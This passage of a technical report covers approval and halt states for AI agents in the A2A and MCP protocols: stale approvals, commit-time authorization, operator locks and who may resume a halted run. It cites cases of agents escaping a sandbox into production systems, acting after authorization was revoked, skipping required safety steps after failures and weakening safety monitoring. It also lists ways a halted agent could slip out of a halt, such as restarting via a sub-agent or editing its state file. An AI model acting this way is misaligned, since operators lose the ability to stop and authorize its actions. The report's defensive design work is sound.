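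AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from an open project that builds identity tools for agents, describes an approval request passing up a chain of agents. An engineer asks an orchestrator to find out why an online checkout has slowed down and to fix it if that is safe. The orchestrator gives the job to a specialist agent, which finds that restarting the payments service would help but that a rule requires approval for the restart. The specialist's task changes to AUTH_REQUIRED, followed by the orchestrator's. The engineer sees the restart request together with the original goal.

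AGNTCY argues that the engineer needs both to make a good decision. A server can enforce only the action, though, because it can check whether a permission covers restarting the payments service but can't check a request against "fix it if that is safe".

A permission request may also change as it passes up a chain of agents if each one rewrites it. In the handoff experiments described earlier, constraints weakened when one agent passed a task to another, and a request could lose details in the same way. It is safer for each agent to pass on the original text and add any comments separately.

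A2A recommends sending the credential directly to the agent that requested it. If it came back down the chain, every agent along the way could read it. When it has to pass through other agents, it should be encrypted and usable only by the agent that requested it.

### What A2A leaves undefined

The A2A protocol covers how an agent asks for authorization, but according to AGNTCY, which quotes section 7.6.4 of the working draft, it does not define the answer's scope, format, period of validity or means of revocation. The agent's developers, the credential's issuer or an extension to the protocol must define these. Section 7.6.4 is not in the original 1.0 release.

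Under the draft, an agent can't treat the change to AUTH_REQUIRED as permission for anything. It also can't assume that a credential obtained during the wait covers later messages on the same task, unless one of those three has defined it that way.

Two agents can therefore follow A2A and still treat the same approval differently. One might take permission to delete 12 duplicate records as covering only those 12, while the other takes it as covering any deletion until the task ends. Some of this freedom is reasonable, since a protocol can't list every action that companies may want to authorize. But almost any approval could include a task ID and an expiry time, and A2A could define standard fields for both.

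A2A requests also have no field for the action the client wants. The agent has to work it out from the text, so an automatic check has nothing definite to compare with its rules. AGNTCY proposes an extension in which the client declares the action and the resources involved. The declaration could only narrow the client's existing permissions, so a client couldn't gain new ones by claiming them. AGNTCY also proposes an authorization record that names the task, action, resource and expiry time, but it does not yet issue such records.

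A2A's experimental *OID4VP In-Task Authorization Extension* defines one way to supply authorization partway through a task. An agent can request specific digital credentials and verify them cryptographically.

### Whether an agent may keep working in AUTH_REQUIRED

A2A's rules neither allow nor forbid background work during AUTH_REQUIRED, so a client can't conclude from that state that the agent has stopped working. The wording does suggest a halt, since the state is "interrupted" and the agent may "continue" once it has the credential.

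While the email sub-agent waits for approval of a message, useful background work such as the copying can safely continue. In this report's terms, the run as a whole is degraded, not awaiting reauthorization. A single A2A task can't show this because it has only one state. The orchestrator can assign the copying and the emailing as separate tasks, so that one shows "working" and the other AUTH_REQUIRED.

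Background work is riskier when the agent might use it to get around the missing permission. AGNTCY cites an OpenAI evaluation in which agents trying to solve a security benchmark escaped their sandbox through a previously unknown flaw and eventually reached production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. During a wait, the harness should therefore allow only actions that the agent's existing permissions clearly cover, and block every other route to the action under review.

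### Tasks in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools. A client in the agent's harness sends tool calls to a server that provides the tools. MCP's Tasks extension is for calls that take a long time or need a person's input. MCP's *Tasks* overview lists approval gates among the extension's uses. A task's status can be working, input_required, completed, failed or cancelled, and the last three are terminal.

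Suppose the copying agent calls a tool that removes duplicate records. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* specification sets out the exchange:

1. The server creates a task and returns its ID, with the status "working".
2. The client checks the task from time to time with a request called `tasks/get`.
3. The server finds 12 duplicates. It changes the status to "input_required" and posts two questions, each with its own key: which copy of each record to keep, and whether to delete the other.
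4. The client shows the questions to the operator and sends the answers in a `tasks/update` request, under the same keys.
5. The server acknowledges the answers and, once it has processed them, changes the status back to "working".

The keys keep the server from applying an answer to the wrong question. It can't reuse a key during a task, and it should ignore answers to questions that it never sent or that have been replaced or already answered. If the operator chooses which copies to keep but doesn't answer the question about deleting, the server can accept that choice and leave the task in input_required.

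MCP has no separate status for authorization, so "What is your name?" and "May I delete these records?" both appear as `input_required`. The client may also pass some requests to a model instead of a person. A server that needs a person's approval should therefore use *elicitation*, MCP's method for asking the user, and the harness must not let the model answer for the user.

### What changed between November 2025 and July 2026

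The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification introduced tasks as an experimental feature. The July 2026 version moved them into an optional extension, which works only if both the client and the server support it.

| | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides to create a task | The side making the request | The server |
| How the server gets input | Through a `tasks/result` call, which stays open until the task ends | The client reads the questions with `tasks/get` and answers with `tasks/update` |
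| Listing tasks | `tasks/list`, where supported | Removed |
| A valid request to cancel | The task shows "cancelled" at once, even if the work continues | The server acknowledges the request, but the work may still finish |
| A tool that reports an error | The task should show "failed" | The task shows "completed", with the error in its result |

The Model Context Protocol redesign proposal calls the old `tasks/result` a "blocking trap" because a client that only needed to answer a question had to keep a connection open for the rest of the task, which could take hours. The proposal also removed `tasks/list` because servers often couldn't match tasks to clients.

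Under the new treatment of errors, a tool that can't log in to a database because its credentials have expired may return an ordinary tool error, and the task then shows "completed". A harness that reads only the status would record a success when the run needs a new credential.

Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) describes a separate method for questions that arise before a task exists. The server replies to the original call with a result marked "input_required", and the client repeats the call with the answers attached. In the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the database company Supabase gives the example of confirming a query that would delete data.

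The redesign seems to have lost one protection. The 2025 version required servers to tie each task to the client's authorization wherever they had that information. The accepted proposal also required servers to check, on every request about a task, that the client may access it. *Zero Auth != Zero Trust*, from the security company Mindgard, points out that the published extension omits this requirement. On a server that doesn't make the check, anyone who obtains a task's ID could read and answer its pending questions, including a request for approval. The extension requires hard-to-guess IDs, but that doesn't help if one leaks through a log.

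### What each protocol can express

| | A2A 1.0 | MCP Tasks, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for information | INPUT_REQUIRED | input_required |
| Waiting for a credential, an approval or renewed authority | AUTH_REQUIRED for all three | input_required for all three |
| Paused by an operator | No state | No status |
| Degraded | No state | No status |
| Matching an answer to its question | By task | By a key for each question |
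| Passing a request up a chain | Defined | Not defined |
| What an approval covers, and for how long | Not defined | Not defined |

A2A makes it clearer that a task lacks authority, while MCP makes it clearer which question an answer belongs to. A system may well use both, with A2A between agents and MCP between an agent and its tools. AGNTCY notes that a single decision could then appear as input_required at one step and AUTH_REQUIRED at the next. The harness between them has to translate, but it can't rely on the status alone, because input_required may only mean that a tool needs a customer's name.

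### Saving the work before asking

*Research-Native by Construction* (2026), by the IdeaHorizon Team, describes a system for scientific projects that run for days with a person present only occasionally. Its design covers several details that the two protocols leave to developers.

The system saves the conversation and a checkpoint of the workspace before it announces a pause, so that any answer refers to something that still exists. If it asked for approval first, a person could approve "the attached plan", and a crash could then destroy the plan before the system had stored it.

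When a sub-agent pauses, its parent pauses too, and so on up to whoever is directing the work. That person or program answers the deepest pause first, because each parent is waiting for a result from the agent below it. If the email sub-agent needs approval for a message, restarting the copying agent first wouldn't help, since the sub-agent would still have no result to return. If the system doesn't accept an answer, that level stays paused.

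The system computes an identifier for each question from the decision, the type of question and the available choices, and it rejects a structured answer whose identifier doesn't match. A typed answer must give a choice's number or match its name exactly, because searching for a word like "delete" would also find it in "don't delete". Operators can set how much the system approves automatically, but even the most permissive setting excludes permission requests and high-risk confirmations.

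The paper doesn't compare the system with others or measure how well its pauses work, so the rules are supported only by the reasoning behind them. That reasoning is fairly strong for saving first and for exact matching. Exact matching sometimes makes people answer twice, but that is a much smaller problem than an unintended deletion.

### The expired credential, message by message

Suppose again that the operator pauses the copying run after batch 32 and resumes it at 9:00 a.m. The harness released the write lock at 2:35, and the run's 60-minute credential expired at 3:00. The operator's console is connected to an orchestrator, which is responsible for Task A and has given the copying to the agent as Task B. Only the database administrator may issue a new credential. A2A has no state for the overnight pause, so both tasks still show "working".

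| Time | Event | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00:00 | The operator presses "resume". The harness finds that the credential has expired and sends nothing to either database. | Working | Working |
| 9:00:01 | The harness confirms that the checkpoint is stored. The copying agent then sends a status update that asks for 60 minutes' access to read and lock the old database and write to the new one. | Working | AUTH_REQUIRED |
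| 9:00:02 | The orchestrator can't issue the credential, so it sends the console a status update with the same text. | AUTH_REQUIRED | AUTH_REQUIRED |
| 9:01:00 | The operator asks how many records remain. The orchestrator forwards the question, and the answer, 24,000, comes back the same way. | AUTH_REQUIRED | AUTH_REQUIRED |
| 9:02:00 | The operator replies "Go ahead" and contacts the administrator. | AUTH_REQUIRED | AUTH_REQUIRED |
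| 9:06:00 | The administrator issues a credential valid until 10:06. It goes directly to the copying agent's harness over an encrypted connection. | AUTH_REQUIRED | AUTH_REQUIRED |
| 9:06:01 | The harness checks that the credential covers both databases, and the copying agent sends a status update. | AUTH_REQUIRED | Working |
| 9:06:02 | The orchestrator receives the update and sends its own. | Working | Working |
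| About 9:35 | The agent has taken the lock again, recopied any records that customers edited overnight, and copied batches 33 to 80. | Completed | Completed |

"Go ahead" at 9:02 rightly changes nothing, because the databases would still refuse the old credential. The check at 9:06:01 also matters because it can catch a new credential with the wrong permissions. If the administrator had issued a read-only credential by mistake, Task B should stay in AUTH_REQUIRED, with a new message stating what is missing.

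The request at 9:00:01 needs only a written explanation to comply with A2A, but a2a-rust, a software library for the protocol, also has fields for the login address, the type of credential and the permissions requested. A console could use these fields to give the administrator a login link.

For one second after 9:06:01, Task A is out of date. If the orchestrator has lost its connection to the copying agent, Task A could stay out of date until the copying ends, because the credential didn't pass through the orchestrator. The administrator might then issue a second credential for a run that is already working. A2A therefore recommends that clients subscribe to a task's updates or keep checking its state.

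If the company authorized the run for one night only, the run needs renewed authority as well as the new credential. That authority might come from a manager who has no access to the databases. Task B would show AUTH_REQUIRED for both waits, so the harness has to record them separately and keep the run halted until it has both the credential and the renewed authority.

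## When an earlier approval no longer covers the action

Suppose the operator approves the deletion of 12 duplicate records from the old database at 2:14 a.m., then pauses the run before the agent deletes any. The harness releases the write lock at 2:35, and at 2:50 a customer changes an address in one of the 12 records, so that record is no longer a duplicate. When the run resumes at 9:00 with a new credential, the harness still has the approval on file, but deleting that record would destroy the new address.

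An approval is stale if the conditions under which someone gave it no longer hold when the agent acts on it. Security engineers call the general problem *time of check to time of use*. A program checks whether it may do something, the situation changes, and the program acts on the old result. The gap may last a fraction of a second in ordinary software, but it can last days for an agent, because a person may take that long to answer and the run may pause again afterwards.

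An approval can become outdated without anyone interfering. *Approved Too Late* (2026) studies software that adjusts a running system that keeps changing between the check and the action.

### How an approval and an action come apart

| What changes | In the copying run | What the harness should record with the approval |
|---|---|---|
| The arguments | The agent's request now lists 13 records | The exact action and its arguments |
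| The data | A customer edits one of the 12 records | The version of each record |
| The policy | The company suspends all deletions during an audit | The policy version |
| The agent | After an update, the delete tool also removes a customer's orders | The versions of the model and the tools |
| The number of uses | The agent deletes the records, someone restores them, and a retry deletes them again | That the approval is good for one use |

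Sometimes the approval never covered the action in the first place. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) examined 17 security advisories for since-fixed flaws in three agent products. In 5, an approval stayed in effect after the facts behind it changed, such as when a script was rewritten or a policy was tightened. In the other 12, the agent acted outside the approval's scope. Seventeen advisories can't show how common each problem is, but they suggest that scope deserves at least as much attention as timing.

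*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads Alice's email and sends the replies she approves. If each approval permits the next use of the Send tool with any arguments, an incoming email with malicious instructions can make the agent send out Alice's private data. Sending that data also uses up the approval, so the system then blocks the reply Alice approved. If the approval covers only the exact reply, the agent can't use it to send anything else.

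According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), LangChain's `interrupt()` and ChatGPT Actions ask for approval of each call but tie that approval to the tool rather than the exact command.

### What to bind an approval to

To bind an approval to something, the harness records that thing with the approval and refuses the action if it no longer matches. Besides the items in the table, the harness should record who gave the approval, when it expires, and which run it belongs to, so that no other run can use it. Developers have to add most of this themselves, because protocols such as A2A don't specify an approval's scope or duration.

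Checking only some of these items can let an unapproved action through. In one of Santos-Grueiro's examples, an agent prepares a software release, and someone then revokes the only approval for it. The software and its destination haven't changed, so a check of only their versions passes and the release goes out without permission.

A system can also allow an action that no live approval covers if it checks each condition separately. Suppose someone gives approval 3 for version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket moves to version 8, and someone gives approval 4 for that version and then revokes it. A system that separately checks for a live approval and a matching version will find the first in approval 3 and the second in approval 4, though no live approval covers version 8. A single approval therefore has to meet every condition. If one approval lapses but another covers the whole action,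 the action can still go ahead.

The service that makes the change should check the approval in the same indivisible step as the change itself. Santos-Grueiro calls this *commit-time authorization*. If one service holds the approvals and another holds the data, the approval service can issue a short-lived, single-use reservation for the exact action. The data service then uses up the reservation as it writes. LangChain and OpenHands, a toolkit for coding agents, don't reread an approval before carrying out the call. In tests on LangChain, adding a commit-time check blocked 28 writes that would otherwise have been made without authority.

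Agents do badly when left to check for themselves whether an approval still applies. Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks with the authorization rule stated in the prompt, then changed the authorization partway through. Without an alert, all five usually finished the task with unauthorized changes, even when they had a tool that would have revealed the problem. A timely notice prevented nearly all such changes by the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models, but fewer by Qwen and Gemma.

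An agent that is refused one action can still continue with another that it has permission to take. In a set of coding tasks, Santos-Grueiro revoked permission for 12 releases to a live service without telling the agents. The permission check blocked all 12, and in 11 cases the agent instead released to a test environment, which it had separate permission to do.

### Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization

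An approval can also go stale because the company has less reason to trust the agent. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a way to keep an agent's authority in line with the evidence for it:

1. The system collects evidence about the agent, such as test results. Evidence counts only if it is both valid (authentic and unexpired) and applicable (the conditions it assumes hold now).
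2. The evidence that counts supports claims, such as "this agent can trade safely without supervision".
3. A policy turns the supported claims into an *envelope*, the agent's current limits. It sets which actions the agent may take, up to what value and with whose approval. The envelope can never exceed a ceiling set by the agent's owner.
4. Each time the envelope changes, in either direction, a version number called the *epoch* goes up by one.

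Every authorization records the epoch in which the system issued it. If that epoch is not the current one, the system rejects the action it authorizes.

Shajari illustrates this with a trading agent whose order waits in a queue. The version numbers below come from that example, and the dollar amounts come from other parts of the paper.

| Event | Limit per order | Current epoch | Epoch on the order |
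|---|---|---|---|
| The system authorizes an $8,000 order, which joins the queue | $10,000 | 41 | 41 |
| The market becomes more volatile than it was in the agent's tests | $10,000 | 41 | 41 |
| The system finds that the test results no longer apply and lowers the limit | $1,000 | 42 | 41 |
| The program that submits orders compares the two epochs and rejects the order | $1,000 | 42 | 41 |

Nobody has edited the policy or changed the agent, so a system that checks only for those changes would submit the order. The test results still correctly describe how the agent did in a calm market, but they don't apply to the current one. To go ahead, the order needs a complete new authorization under epoch 42, and an $8,000 order would not get it.

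Because a single epoch number covers the whole envelope, a change to one permission can invalidate actions that don't depend on it. If the agent loses permission to borrow money, for example, the epoch advances and a waiting $50 order that involves no borrowing becomes invalid. Shajari mentions version numbers that cover only part of the envelope as a possible extension.

The epoch also doesn't track changes that affect one action but not the envelope. If a compliance officer withdraws clearance for the $8,000 order, the agent's limit is still $10,000 and the epoch doesn't change. The customer's 2:50 edit in the copying run is another such change. Shajari's design has a second, optional version number for such cases, but the prototype doesn't include it.

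Shajari tested the prototype on an open-source trading program with a simulated broker. When the market entered conditions the agent had not been tested in, the limit fell from $10,000 to $1,000, the agent lost permission to trade live, and the epoch went from 1 to 2. When the market returned to normal, the agent regained its authority under epoch 3. Given the same evidence, a more tolerant policy let the agent keep trading live with a $5,000 limit. Changing the color theme of a dashboard had no effect, as it should.

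The test closest to the queue example didn't use an actual queue. Shajari authorized an order under epoch 1 and presented it after the epoch had moved to 2. The prototype rejected the order, and the broker received nothing.

These are scripted tests of one prototype in one simulated domain. They show that the mechanism can work as designed, but not that it would stop a stale order at a real broker, which could accept the order between the epoch check and the epoch advancing. The mechanism also depends on someone or something noticing the change, so the epoch stays at 41 if the market becomes volatile and nothing reports it.

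### Faramesh's DEFER outcome

An approval can already be out of date when the approver gives it, because the rules may have changed while the request was waiting. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a control layer between agents and their tools that accounts for this by evaluating each action against the current policy and the recorded state of the system. The layer returns PERMIT, DENY or DEFER. DEFER suspends the action until something changes, such as a person approving it.

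Faramesh adds the approval to *S* and evaluates the action again, rather than releasing it on the approval alone. Suppose the copying agent asks at 2:10 to delete the 12 records, and the policy requires a person's approval. *S* contains no approval, so the result is DEFER. At 2:12 the company suspends all deletions for an audit. The operator, who hasn't heard about the audit, approves the deletion at 2:14. Faramesh records the approval, evaluates the deletion under the new policy and returns DENY. A harness that treated the approval as the final decision would have deleted the records during the audit.

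The action may also be delayed after a PERMIT, so a PERMIT can have an expiry time and a single-use limit, and an operator can revoke it. If the action hasn't happened by the expiry time, Faramesh has to evaluate it again. In tests on one computer, none of 50,000 attempts to act under an outdated policy version succeeded.

Faramesh compares an action with its approval by converting the action to a standard form and computing a short fingerprint of it. Three differently worded requests to deploy the payments service to production have the same fingerprint, so rewording a request doesn't void its approval. By default, Faramesh carries out an action with a given fingerprint only once, so the approval can't be used again. A task that needs the same action twice requires a rule that allows it.

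Evaluating again helps only if *P* or *S* includes whatever has changed. If *S* doesn't contain the version of each customer record, Faramesh would permit the 9:00 deletion.

### Recovery plans that work once

Agents also change their own plans, usually after something fails. An operator might approve an upload on the understanding that the agent will first scan the file for private data. If the scanner is down, the agent may find a way to upload the file without a scan.

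In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They tested seven models released between 2024 and 2026 on tasks that involved editing files, uploading them or querying databases. Each task required a protective step, such as a backup, a scan or an access check. The researchers did not interfere with some of the 756 runs, made tools fail at random in others, and made the protective step fail in the rest.

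Agents carried on without the protection after a failure in 41 of 249 runs when the protective step was the target, compared with 9 of 247 when failures were random. In 39 of those 50 runs the agent still completed the task, so a check of the result alone would have found nothing wrong. Agents also acted without the required protection in 84 of 251 runs where nothing failed.

In a second experiment, with 1,296 runs on four models, clearer information about the failure didn't reliably help. In 68 runs, agents went ahead even after a tool had given them authentic evidence that the protection was missing.

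Ma and colleagues built a system called ARGUS to enforce these protections. An agent whose original plan has failed can propose a new one, and for files and uploads ARGUS tests it on copies of the data. If every step meets the security requirements, ARGUS issues a plan identifier that works once and only for the state of the data at that moment. When the agent submits the plan, ARGUS uses up the identifier and compares the recorded state with the current one. If they differ, ARGUS rejects the plan and the agent has to get a new one validated. ARGUS also rechecks the requirements before each step.

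In a third experiment, with 864 runs, agents lost a protection 97 times without ARGUS and never in the 576 runs scheduled with it. This would be expected if every action has to pass through the check, so the effect on task completion is more informative. Among tasks where the protective step had failed, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 when ARGUS only blocked unsafe actions and 21 of 33 when ARGUS also suggested safe alternatives. Little of this improvement can come from the single-use plans, because agents carried out only 21 of them in the whole experiment.

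Binding a plan to the state of the data also failed to stop operations whose authority had changed. Ma and colleagues ran 448 scripted cases involving files, uploads, databases and payments, half with the original ARGUS and half with a version that rechecks authority at each sensitive step. In 112 cases for each version, the authority behind the plan changed before the final operation, for example because someone revoked it, it expired, or the service that confirms it went offline. The original version rejected none of these operations, and the version with live checks rejected all of them. The version with live checks still allowed legitimate recoveries in all 16 cases where the authority remained valid.

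### Fixed approvers or current rules

These designs all check an action against current conditions. *How does an agent wait days for a human decision?*, a guide from Akka, which makes software for long-running agents, describes a design that keeps part of the rules fixed. When a run pauses for approval, the software saves the proposed action, the evidence for it, the policy that required human approval and the list of people who may decide. That list applies for the whole wait, even if the policy changes.

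Akka fixes the list of approvers because a later change to permissions could otherwise widen it without anyone noticing. If only the finance team may approve a payment on Monday, an engineer who gains new permissions on Tuesday shouldn't be able to approve it. Fixed rules are also predictable, because people who receive a request know it is theirs to decide.

The argument for applying current rules to waiting requests is that companies usually tighten a rule because they have found a problem. If waiting requests stay under the old rule, the fix doesn't apply to actions the company could still stop.

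A harness can combine the two approaches by fixing who may decide, as Akka does, and rechecking whether the action may happen, as Faramesh and Shajari's system do.

They do conflict when the list of approvers goes out of date. Suppose an agent requests approval on Monday to delete some records, and only the data manager may approve the request. The manager leaves the company on Tuesday, and a successor starts on Wednesday.

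| | Approvers fixed on Monday | Approvers under current rules |
|---|---|---|
| The manager hasn't answered | The successor can't decide. The former manager still can if their account works, and otherwise the request waits for its deadline. | The successor can decide, and the former manager can't. |
| The manager approved on Monday, but the deletion is due on Thursday | The approval stands. | It depends on whether the rule requires the approver to hold the job when deciding or when the agent acts. |

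Current rules work better for a request that is still unanswered. A former employee shouldn't be able to authorize a deletion, and relying on someone to have closed that employee's account is a weak safeguard.

If the manager approved the deletion before leaving, the approval should normally stand. The manager was entitled to decide at the time, and companies don't usually cancel a manager's past decisions when the manager leaves. If the manager left because of misconduct, someone can revoke that particular approval. The harness should still check on Thursday that the deletion itself is allowed.

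Requiring an approver to have been on the list when the run paused, and to still qualify when deciding, would avoid most of the trouble. Removals would then take effect immediately, and nobody could be added to the list unnoticed. In this example nobody qualifies after Tuesday, so the harness should flag the request for reassignment as soon as the manager leaves.

### Whether rechecking makes approvals worthless

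Rechecking inconveniences operators. An operator who approves a deletion and goes home expects to find it done in the morning. If approvals keep lapsing over small changes, operators will have to approve the same actions repeatedly and may stop reading the requests. In one payment case that Ma and colleagues tested, a fee rose from 20 to 21, still within the permitted limit, but the payment needed a new approval.

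The objection is a good reason to choose carefully what an approval depends on, but it doesn't justify acting on a stale approval. The harness can treat the operator's approval as covering 12 separate deletions, so the edit at 2:50 cancels the approval for only one. At 9:00 it can delete the other 11 and ask the operator about the remaining one, showing the old and new addresses. The operator can answer in a few seconds, but a deleted address may be impossible to recover.

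This wouldn't work if the 12 deletions only made sense together. In a transfer between two accounts, for example, carrying out the withdrawal without the deposit would be worse than doing neither.

An approver can also allow a range in advance, such as "pay this if the fee is no more than 25". The rise to 21 would then need no new approval, but the approver gives up the chance to object to any fee up to 25. A range may be the only workable choice for values that change constantly. An approval for an exact share price could lapse before the approver finished reading the request, but "buy 100 shares at no more than $50 each, before 4:00 p.m." would remain usable as the price moved.

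## Who may end an intermediate state

An approval must match the action it permits and come from someone entitled to give it. A command that ends a halt must likewise come from someone entitled to send it. Suppose the operator pauses the copying run at 2:16 a.m. to look at a suspicious record. At 2:20 the orchestrator detects that one of its agents has been idle for four minutes, treats this as a stall and sends "resume". The harness accepts that command from any sender, so the agent starts copying again while the operator is still reading the record.

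### Latching and manual reset

An emergency stop button on a factory machine stays in once pressed, and the machine can't start until someone resets the button, even if the danger has passed. A state is *latched* if it outlasts its cause until an authorized party resets it.

The emergency stop standard from ISO (1996), the international standards body, barred any start command from taking effect until the emergency stop is reset. The next edition (ISO, 2006) required a manual reset and a button that latches mechanically. Under IEC 60204-1, the standard that defines the three stop categories, a reset "shall not restart the machinery but only permit restarting" (quoted in ABB's *AC500-S safety user manual*).

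ISO 13849-1, which covers the safety-related parts of control systems, has similar rules for stops triggered by a guard, such as when a gate opens while the machine is running. Under its 2015 edition, the stop lasts until a safe restart is possible. If the risk assessment calls for it, a person must also confirm this with a separate, deliberate action. This action, called a manual reset, only prepares the controls to accept a start command. The research institute of Germany's accident insurers (IFA, 2017) lists manual reset and restart as separate safety functions. In its example of a reset, a worker acknowledges that nobody is left in the area behind the guard.

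According to PLCnext's *Implementation of safety requirements from applicable standards*, the reset may work only while all the safety functions and protective equipment are in working order. The controls must also respond when the button is released, not while it is pressed. Otherwise a worker could tape the button down, and every stop would reset automatically. An agent setting such as "always resume" has the same effect, since every pause then ends automatically.

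Sometimes the person at the reset button can't see the whole danger zone. Fortress Safety's *What is the correct way to restart machinery safely* describes the standard's remedy, a second button inside the zone. The worker presses that one first, then leaves and presses the outside button within a time limit. An agent's operator has a similar problem, because the console shows the run but not the databases it has been changing. A harness could require the operator to open the affected records before it accepts a reset.

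Separate "reset" and "resume" commands are useful for agents because the right person to give each one may differ. If a count shows that 12 copied records are missing, a data engineer might find them at 4:00 a.m. and reset the halt. The operator may still want to wait until evening to resume, since the run will need the write lock again and customers use the database during the day.

### The lockout rule

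US law also specifies who may allow a machine under repair to restart. Rule 1910.147 from OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, protects workers from machines that start up or release stored energy during servicing. The worker shuts the machine down, isolates it from its power supply and puts a lock on the isolating switch. The lock must identify the worker who applied it, and the same worker must remove it. This is probably because that worker knows best when they are clear of the machine.

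If a crew is working on the machine, each member puts a personal lock on a shared lockbox and removes it when they finish, so the machine can't start until every lock is off. Employers also need a procedure for shift changes that transfers protection from the outgoing worker to the incoming one without a gap.

The rule has an exception for a worker who isn't available. The employer may direct someone else to remove the lock, but only under a documented procedure that is as safe as removal by its owner. At a minimum, the employer must:

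- verify that the worker is not at the facility
- make all reasonable efforts to tell the worker that the lock is off
- make sure the worker knows before starting work there again

These conditions also apply to using a master key. Guidance on J. J. Keller's compliance site allows one only if the employer directs its use and follows the same procedure, and calls "one person, one lock, one key" the preferred practice.

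Some workplaces put warning tags on switches instead of locking them. OSHA requires training on the tags' limits, because a tag doesn't physically hold a switch in place and may give people a false sense of security. Telling an agent "Don't continue until I say so" in its conversation is like using a tag, because the agent is still able to continue unless a block in the harness stops it, as a lock would.

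A harness can treat an operator's stop as a named lock. In the example above, the stop at 2:16 would carry the operator's name and reason, and the orchestrator's "resume" at 2:20 would not remove it. If a security analyst stops the same run at 2:30, the run has two locks and can't continue until both people have removed theirs. The night operator should hand the stop to the day operator before going home at 6:00. If the night operator forgets, the day operator can follow the absent-worker procedure: check the rota, try to call the night operator, read the recorded reason, remove the stop and leave a message.

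The analogy is weak because restarting an agent rarely puts its operator in physical danger. The operator's role matters because they know why the run stopped. Someone else can use that knowledge if it is written down, so a company can reasonably make the exception easier to use for agents than for machines. A stop with no recorded reason should be treated as strictly as one on a machine.

### Two kinds of halt on the Therac-25

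The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 (Leveson and Turner, 1993, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*).

*The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to that article, describes two ways the machine could halt after detecting an error. A "treatment suspend" required a complete reset of the machine. A "treatment pause", which the designers considered less serious, required only the P key, for "proceed". The machine then continued with the same settings. The operator could do this up to five times before the machine suspended treatment and demanded a reset. (In PackML, by contrast, a suspended machine is the one that restarts most easily.)

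Halts were frequent. A therapist at one clinic reported that some days had about 40 dose-rate malfunctions. Many messages were just the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual didn't explain.

On 21 March 1986, a patient at a cancer center in Tyler, Texas, was due to receive 180 rads of radiation to the upper back. The operator typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron, quickly corrected it and turned on the beam. The machine shut down with "Malfunction 54" and a treatment pause. The display showed that 6 of 202 units had been delivered, so the patient seemed to have received almost nothing, and the operator pressed P to resume treatment. The machine shut down again with the same message.

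The first shot had felt like an electric shock or hot coffee on the patient's back, and the patient was getting up to find help when the second one came. The operator didn't know this because the video display was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. Later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads. The patient died five months later.

The operator had good reason to think that pressing P was safe. According to Leveson and Turner, earlier halts had caused nothing worse than inconvenience. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified to becoming insensitive to the malfunctions, and to learning in training that the machine had "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible.

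A software fault caused the overdoses, not the ease of resuming treatment. The fault occurred when an operator edited the settings quickly, and the first patient received one overdose before anyone had pressed P. Pressing P then exposed the patient to a second. A full reset would have taken longer, and the patient would probably have been off the table by then. Three weeks later, the same fault killed another patient in Tyler. That time the intercom worked, and the operator heard the patient and ran into the room instead of pressing the key.

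The Therac-25's worst design decision was to treat halts like Malfunction 54 as minor. A technician later testified that this message meant the dose was either too high or too low. A machine that can't distinguish between the two should respond as if the worse one has happened, but the Therac-25 let the operator resume with a keypress. The limit of five presses was no protection against a fault that could cause serious harm the first time the operator resumed.

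For the copying run, the equivalent is a timeout during batch 32. If the harness can't determine whether the records arrived, it shouldn't offer a one-key "resume" that sends them again, even if the last 40 timeouts were harmless.

### Whether an agent may end its own halt

The argument against letting an agent end a halt that someone else imposed on it has four premises, none of which depends on the agent intending harm.

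1. Someone imposed the halt because of a doubt about the agent's work, conduct or authority. This is true of an operator's stop, a failed record count or a revoked grant. It isn't true of a rate limit, which has nothing to do with how well the agent is working.
2. Ending the halt requires a judgement that the doubt no longer applies. This follows from the first premise, unless the halt was a mistake. Even then, someone has to judge that it was.
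3. An agent making that judgement depends on the same model, context and tools that are in doubt. If a faulty tool hid 12 missing records the first time, a recount with that tool will probably hide them again. An agent with a separate, reliable way to count would be less vulnerable.
4. An agent with an unfinished task tends to judge in favor of continuing. The evidence for this is indirect. In the experiments by Ma and colleagues, agents sometimes went ahead after a tool had given them authentic evidence that a required protection was missing. ABC News reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had disclosed cases of agents reading routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

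If all four hold, the agent's decision to resume is poor evidence that resuming is safe, and the agent will tend to err by resuming when it is unsafe.

A simpler argument doesn't need the third or fourth premise. If an agent can end a halt, the halt lasts only as long as the agent agrees with it. Operators usually halt an agent because they don't yet know whether to trust its judgement. The halt therefore has to hold while they find out, even if the agent's judgement is excellent.

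Both arguments still allow the agent to inform the decision. It may know that the suspicious record is a leftover test entry, and it can send the operator the evidence and ask to continue. But the harness has to block indirect ways out of the halt as well as the "resume" command. Otherwise, a halted agent could ask a sub-agent to resume it, start a new run of the same task or edit the file that stores its state.

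Microsoft wants to train its models to accept halts, and published a draft code of conduct for them on 14 September 2026. *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reports that the models must never resist correction or shutdown and must treat any breach of the code as a failure. An agent that overrode a stop to finish its task would therefore have failed, even if the result was good. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) adds that sub-agents must also honor shutdown instructions. Microsoft opened the draft to six weeks of public comment and intends the revised code to guide model development from 2027.

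Such training could make agents less likely to look for a way around a halt, which matters because no harness blocks every route. For the same reason, "never resist shutdown" should also cover restarting afterwards. An agent that obeys a stop at 2:16 and restarts itself at 2:20 has complied for only four minutes. The harness still has to enforce the halt, because training doesn't guarantee that an agent will comply.

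### Three objections to requiring a person

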